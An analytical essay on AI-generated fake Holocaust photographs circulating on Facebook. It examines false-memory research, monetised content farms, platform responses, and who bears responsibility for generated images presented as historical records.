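The study counts every wrong answer as a false memory. But people who saw the same photographs twice also got an average of 2.3 answers wrong, so some of the errors in the table come from forgetting and guessing. The difference between the groups is still large, and people were more confident in the errors caused by the altered videos.

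Participants had been told that the second set was "filtered", and each picture carried a label saying so. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that such labels may not be enough. That is plausible, but every group saw the label, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. It also tested memory only a few minutes later, and only for photographs on a screen.

*Changing beliefs about past public events with believable and unbelievable doctored photographs* (2018) provides better evidence about warnings. It reports three experiments using photographs of the 2012 Olympic torch relay in London and the 2011 royal wedding, doctored to include protesters and unrest. Some participants saw a doctored picture with a written disclaimer, or one edited too badly to be believable. Even these pictures could influence beliefs about the event. If that result holds for generated images, someone who posts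 an invented scene with a small "AI" tag may overestimate how well the tag prevents false beliefs.

No one in these experiments first learned of an event from a generated picture. Most people who see an image of 1945 on Facebook have no memories of 1945 to distort, so the worry is what they will come to believe.

### Prisoners who looked well fed

Soviet troops liberated Auschwitz on 27 January 1945. Shortly after the eightieth anniversary, Williams (2025), in *History being rewritten with AI images of The Beatles, Auschwitz liberation*, examined a Facebook picture that supposedly showed prisoners just after the Soviets arrived. The prisoners seem well clothed and well fed, unlike the people in genuine photographs from that month, and their arms are in impossible positions. The caption correctly named the camp and the occasion, but the picture misrepresents what the camp had done to its prisoners.

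The people in other posts were invented too. One post showed a curly-haired girl on a tricycle and named her as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died in Auschwitz. CP24's *‘Incredibly offensive’: Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025) reports that no such victim existed. A page called "90's History" instead copied the names and dates of real victims from the Auschwitz Memorial's posts and attached invented faces. The Memorial called this "a profound act of disrespect", according to PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025).

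Much of the motive for making these images is money. In August 2025 a BBC investigation traced many of them to people in Pakistan who were earning money from a scheme in which Meta, Facebook's owner, pays for popular posts. One account holder claimed to have made $20,000 from such schemes, which the BBC could not verify. Fazal Rahman, who works in the same Facebook groups but says he makes no Holocaust images, did not know what the word "Holocaust" meant when the BBC first asked him. He estimated that a view from the West was worth eight times as much as one from Asia.

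Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* reports that the Memorial complained to Meta, which answered that the posts broke none of its policies and would stay up. After the BBC asked about them, Meta removed several pages and groups, including some the Memorial had already flagged. It still held that the images did not violate its content rules, but the pages had broken its rules on spam and impersonation. "90's History", for example, had once called itself the Tennessee State Fire Marshal's Office. Meta's ban on impersonation evidently did not extend to presenting a generated girl as someone who had died in Auschwitz.

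On 13 January 2026, German memorials and archives published an open letter, Stiftung Hamburger Gedenkstätten und Lernorte's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026). They asked platforms to look for fabricated Holocaust images without waiting for complaints, let users report them as misinformation, stop paying the accounts that post them, label all AI content, and work with memorials on detection. Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, backed labelling and, where necessary, removal, according to Rinke and Mackenzie's *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery*. The media researcher Jan-Hinrik Schmidt was pessimistic, saying in Leibniz-HBI's *AI-Generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) that platforms have little interest in regulating any content while American politicians treat regulation as an attack on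 free speech.

The posts continued, and Possin (2026), in *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, collected 100 of them between June and August 2026, mainly about the Neuengamme camp near Hamburg. Most told hopeful stories of liberation and solidarity. Facebook had labelled 34% of the posts as AI-generated, but only 16% of the videos. The sample was not random, so these figures may not hold for the whole platform. On 9 August the Auschwitz Memorial again complained that platforms were letting fabricated images spread without effective moderation or clear warnings.

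Some of the people in these posts are still alive. Peter Kraus, a retired obstetrician in Queensland, survived the Nazi camps as a child. He found a Facebook post about himself with a generated portrait that left out the glasses he wore at eight. The text got his birth year and birthplace wrong and placed him at Auschwitz, although his train had turned aside after a bomb hit a bridge. "It is made up, but not totally," he told Summers in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*.

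Nobody has measured how many viewers believed these posts, and tens of thousands of likes don't show how many did. The clearest sign of damage is that some people now take real photographs for fakes. Pawel Sawicki, the Memorial's spokesman, told the BBC that people had begun commenting on the Memorial's own posts that the photographs were AI-generated. He also fears that invented victims will help people who want to say that "the whole thing is made up", as he put it in NDTV's *Auschwitz Museum Warns Against Fake AI Images Of Victims*.

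### Making a picture and vouching for it

Making the liberation picture and telling the public that it was a photograph of Auschwitz are separate acts, though one person may have done both. Most of the harm comes from the false claim.

Phillip Toledano made a convincing roll of film that Robert Capa never shot, and said that it was invented. If a stranger posted one frame as a real photograph of D-Day, the stranger would be responsible for the deception, even without having made the image. Toledano might share some of the blame if he had ignored an easy way to prevent it, such as putting a mark inside the frame.

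Making a picture can also be wrong when nobody takes it for a record, as with a degrading image of a former partner. In Peter Kraus's case, a clear label would have removed the false claim that this was his photograph, but he could still have objected to a stranger inventing his childhood face to earn money from clicks.

Whoever presents a generated picture as a record also vouches for the details the software added, such as the houses in a generated view of Pachena Bay. If the software gives prisoners in a picture of Auschwitz warm coats that nobody asked for, the person who captions it as a record is still claiming that prisoners there looked like this. That person could have checked the details or left the caption off.

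### The lift that stopped on the wrong floor

Some philosophers think that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. The classic statement is Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between courses of action.
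2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the user is responsible, and if it explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A machine that learns after it leaves the factory changes its own rules of operation, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. So for some of what it does, nobody is responsible.

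One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer didn't program that behaviour and couldn't have foreseen it. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas can't close.

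Unlike the lift, a typical image generator doesn't learn while people use it. But its output is also unpredictable in detail to both the user and the developers, which is what matters to the argument.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that someone who can't predict a particular act doesn't have enough control. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will knock over, but knows that it may well knock one over. Matthias concedes a similar point in a footnote, saying that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He treats that as a separate matter, though for generated pictures it is often the main one.

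Whatever the generator did to the prisoners' arms and coats, a person wrote the caption identifying the scene as Auschwitz, so there is no gap in responsibility for that claim. If they knew the picture was generated, they lied. If they believed it was real, their blame depends on how easily they could have checked, and one would expect more checking from a history page than from someone posting to a few friends.

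Someone who only shares a picture has little control over how far it spreads. If 20,000 people share the liberation picture and each share reaches 50 others, it gets a million views, and each sharer accounts for 0.005% of them. Most of the sharers probably thought the picture was real and wanted to honour the dead, and those people are hardly to blame.

The person who posted the picture for money is responsible for the million views, because they were hoping people would share it. It would be different if an artist had posted the picture with a clear label and an automatic tool had cropped the label off as people copied it. The artist would have told the truth, and the sharers would have been deceived without anyone deciding to deceive them. Whether anyone was to blame would then depend on whether the people who built or ran the tool should have noticed what it was doing. A sharer's position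 also changes if they learn that the picture is false and leave it up, since they now know what they are showing people.

**An automated account made and posted it.** This case is the closest to the lift. The BBC found videos explaining how to use AI models to produce fake historical images and text continuously. In one, the creator asked a chatbot for important historical events to make posts about, and the chatbot's list included the Holocaust. Suppose an operator tells a program to run a popular history page and then goes away. The program chooses Auschwitz, a subject the operator never thought about, then writes the prompt and the caption and posts the result.

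The operator couldn't have predicted this post, but could easily have predicted posts like it. Some of the groups the BBC looked at posted more than 50 times a day, which makes about 18,000 posts a year. Even if only one post in a thousand passed off an invented atrocity as real, the chance of getting through a year without one would be

$$0.999^{18{,}250} \approx 0.00000001,$$

or about one in 85 million. (The rate is invented. A page that consists of fake photographs would do far worse.) The operator lacks control over each post but has full control over whether the page exists, what it may publish and whether anyone checks.

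Matthias could answer that the same is true of the lift, since he thinks machines that learn by trial and error unavoidably make mistakes. But people in a ninety-storey building need lifts and may reasonably accept an occasional bad wait, whereas nobody needs a machine that produces false photographs of concentration camps unsupervised.

A real gap in responsibility is possible in a narrower case. Suppose the operator instructs the program to label every picture, tests it for months without a failure, and checks its posts each morning. One night the program omits the label and describes its own output as an archive photograph. If no reasonable person would have expected this, perhaps nobody deserves blame for what viewers believed before the morning check. Someone still has to take the post down, correct it and explain what happened, most obviously the operator. An operator who has done nothing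 by midday is to blame if the post misleads viewers after that.

### The platform's share

A platform doesn't usually make the pictures or write the captions, and it can't inspect everything its users post. But Meta chose to pay people for popular posts, and Matthias's argument doesn't apply to that choice. A company that does this can expect some of them to post whatever is most moving, true or not. Once the Auschwitz Memorial wrote to tell it which pages were doing so, Meta also knew of specific cases.

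The memorials' letter says that platform operators have "a particular responsibility". Of its five demands, cutting off payment looks the most promising, at least against people like those the BBC found, who were doing it for the money. It would do little to stop people who post the images to spread denial. Labels are worth having, but the experiments on disclaimers give reason to doubt that labels would undo the effect of a moving picture, even if Facebook labelled all such posts instead of about a third of them.

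### An employer for the software

One proposal would avoid most of the argument about control by treating the software like an employee. In many legal systems, employers must pay for harm their employees wrongly cause in the course of their work, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves. If a bakery's driver carelessly hits a cyclist on a delivery round, the cyclist can claim against the bakery. On this model, the operator of the automated history page would be responsible for its posts even if the operator had never thought about Auschwitz.

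This model of responsibility has some advantages. It puts the burden on the party that profits and gives that party a reason to supervise. It would also stop an operator from defending a post by saying that the software chose the topic.

Employers' liability fits less well in other ways. The bakery pays because its driver did something wrong, and it is doubtful whether software can do wrong in the relevant sense. A court could get around this by asking whether a human assistant who had posted the same thing would have been at fault. It is also unclear who the employer is. The operator gave the instructions, the developer trained the software, and Meta paid for the results. Meta looks more like a magazine that buys work from freelancers, and employers' liability usually doesn't apply to freelancers.

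Peter Kraus could bring a complaint about his own portrait, but Hannelore Kaufmann never existed, so she has no relatives who could claim compensation for her invented death. The harm in her case is to public knowledge, which a rule about compensating individuals doesn't cover.

The employer model also doesn't determine who is to blame. A bakery that hired carefully and maintained its vans owes the cyclist money even though it did nothing wrong. When nobody is to blame, the model still requires somebody to pay. Paying would also not make the operator the picture's author in the ordinary sense.

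### Less credit and the same blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that when generative tools remove the need for effort, users lose much of the credit for good results but can still be blamed as much for bad ones. They start from what they describe as traditional theories of blame, which hold that a person must have put in effort, shown some talent or made a sacrifice to deserve credit, but need only have been reckless or negligent to deserve blame. They expect this loss of credit to produce "achievement gaps", useful results that no one can claim as an achievement.

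They write about text, but their argument also applies to images. A user who generates a beautiful picture of a flooded street in ten seconds deserves little praise for it, but the same lack of effort doesn't excuse a user who generates a false picture of Auschwitz and posts it as real.

The comparison is a little unfair because it weighs praise for making one picture against blame for presenting another. The asymmetry shrinks if both users are judged on what they presented. A curator who uses a generated view of a village and explains which parts the evidence supports deserves credit for that care, regardless of who or what drew the houses. If both users are judged on what they made, effort can increase blame as well as praise. A forger who spends a month getting the film grain right shows more determination to deceive than someone who posts the first result.

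The asymmetry does hold for carelessness. Careless posters are to blame because they didn't make enough effort, and using a faster tool doesn't excuse that. If anything, the tool saves them time they could use to check the caption.

### Robin's blog post

Ordinary people seem to judge responsibility in roughly this way. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore about a character called Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin wrote the post unaided, with a standard language model, or with a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post either helps many people or is full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated the credit or blame Robin deserved from 0 to 100.

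Using the standard model lowered Robin's credit by about 25 points in the United States, 19 in Britain and 12 in China. It did not significantly change the blame in the United States or China, but raised it by 11 points in Britain, which goes further than the theory predicted. Robin got about as much credit with the personalised model as with no AI, perhaps because people counted the effort that had gone into the earlier writing.

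(Singapore is missing from these comparisons with unaided writing because a programming error spoiled that part of the survey.) Robin only skims the post in every version, so the study tests blame for carelessness, where the asymmetry is most plausible. It doesn't show what people would say about a user who checked the post thoroughly and still missed an error. Earp and colleagues also warn against comparing the credit scores directly with the blame scores, because the survey measured them on separate scales.

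Other results suggest that the share people give to the human depends on more than the human's work. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) examined the sale of the *Edmond de Belamy* portrait at Christie's. It found that describing an AI system as an agent rather than a tool made people see it as more like a human, which affected how they treated the artists and engineers. Research by Formosa and colleagues suggested that part of the penalty for using AI may be a penalty for using help of any kind.

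The effect of wording is a reason to be careful about using such surveys as evidence of who the author is. The same people wrote the code, chose the portrait and had it framed, whether a press release calls the software an agent or a tool. If their credit changes with the word, at least some of the judgements depend on the word rather than the work. This effect of wording also gives anyone who wants to avoid blame a motive to write "the AI decided" in an apology.

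The surveys matter more if authorship is partly a social role, as it is in copyright law. A legislature deciding whom to protect has reason to ask what the public thinks is fair, and a publisher has reason to ask what readers assume when they see a name under a picture. Even then, the surveys need to ask about authorship. Participants in the study of Robin said how much credit or blame Robin deserved for the consequences of a post, not who had written it. Someone who captions another person's generated picture "Auschwitz, January 1945" deserves a great deal of blame for what follows, but is the author only of the caption.
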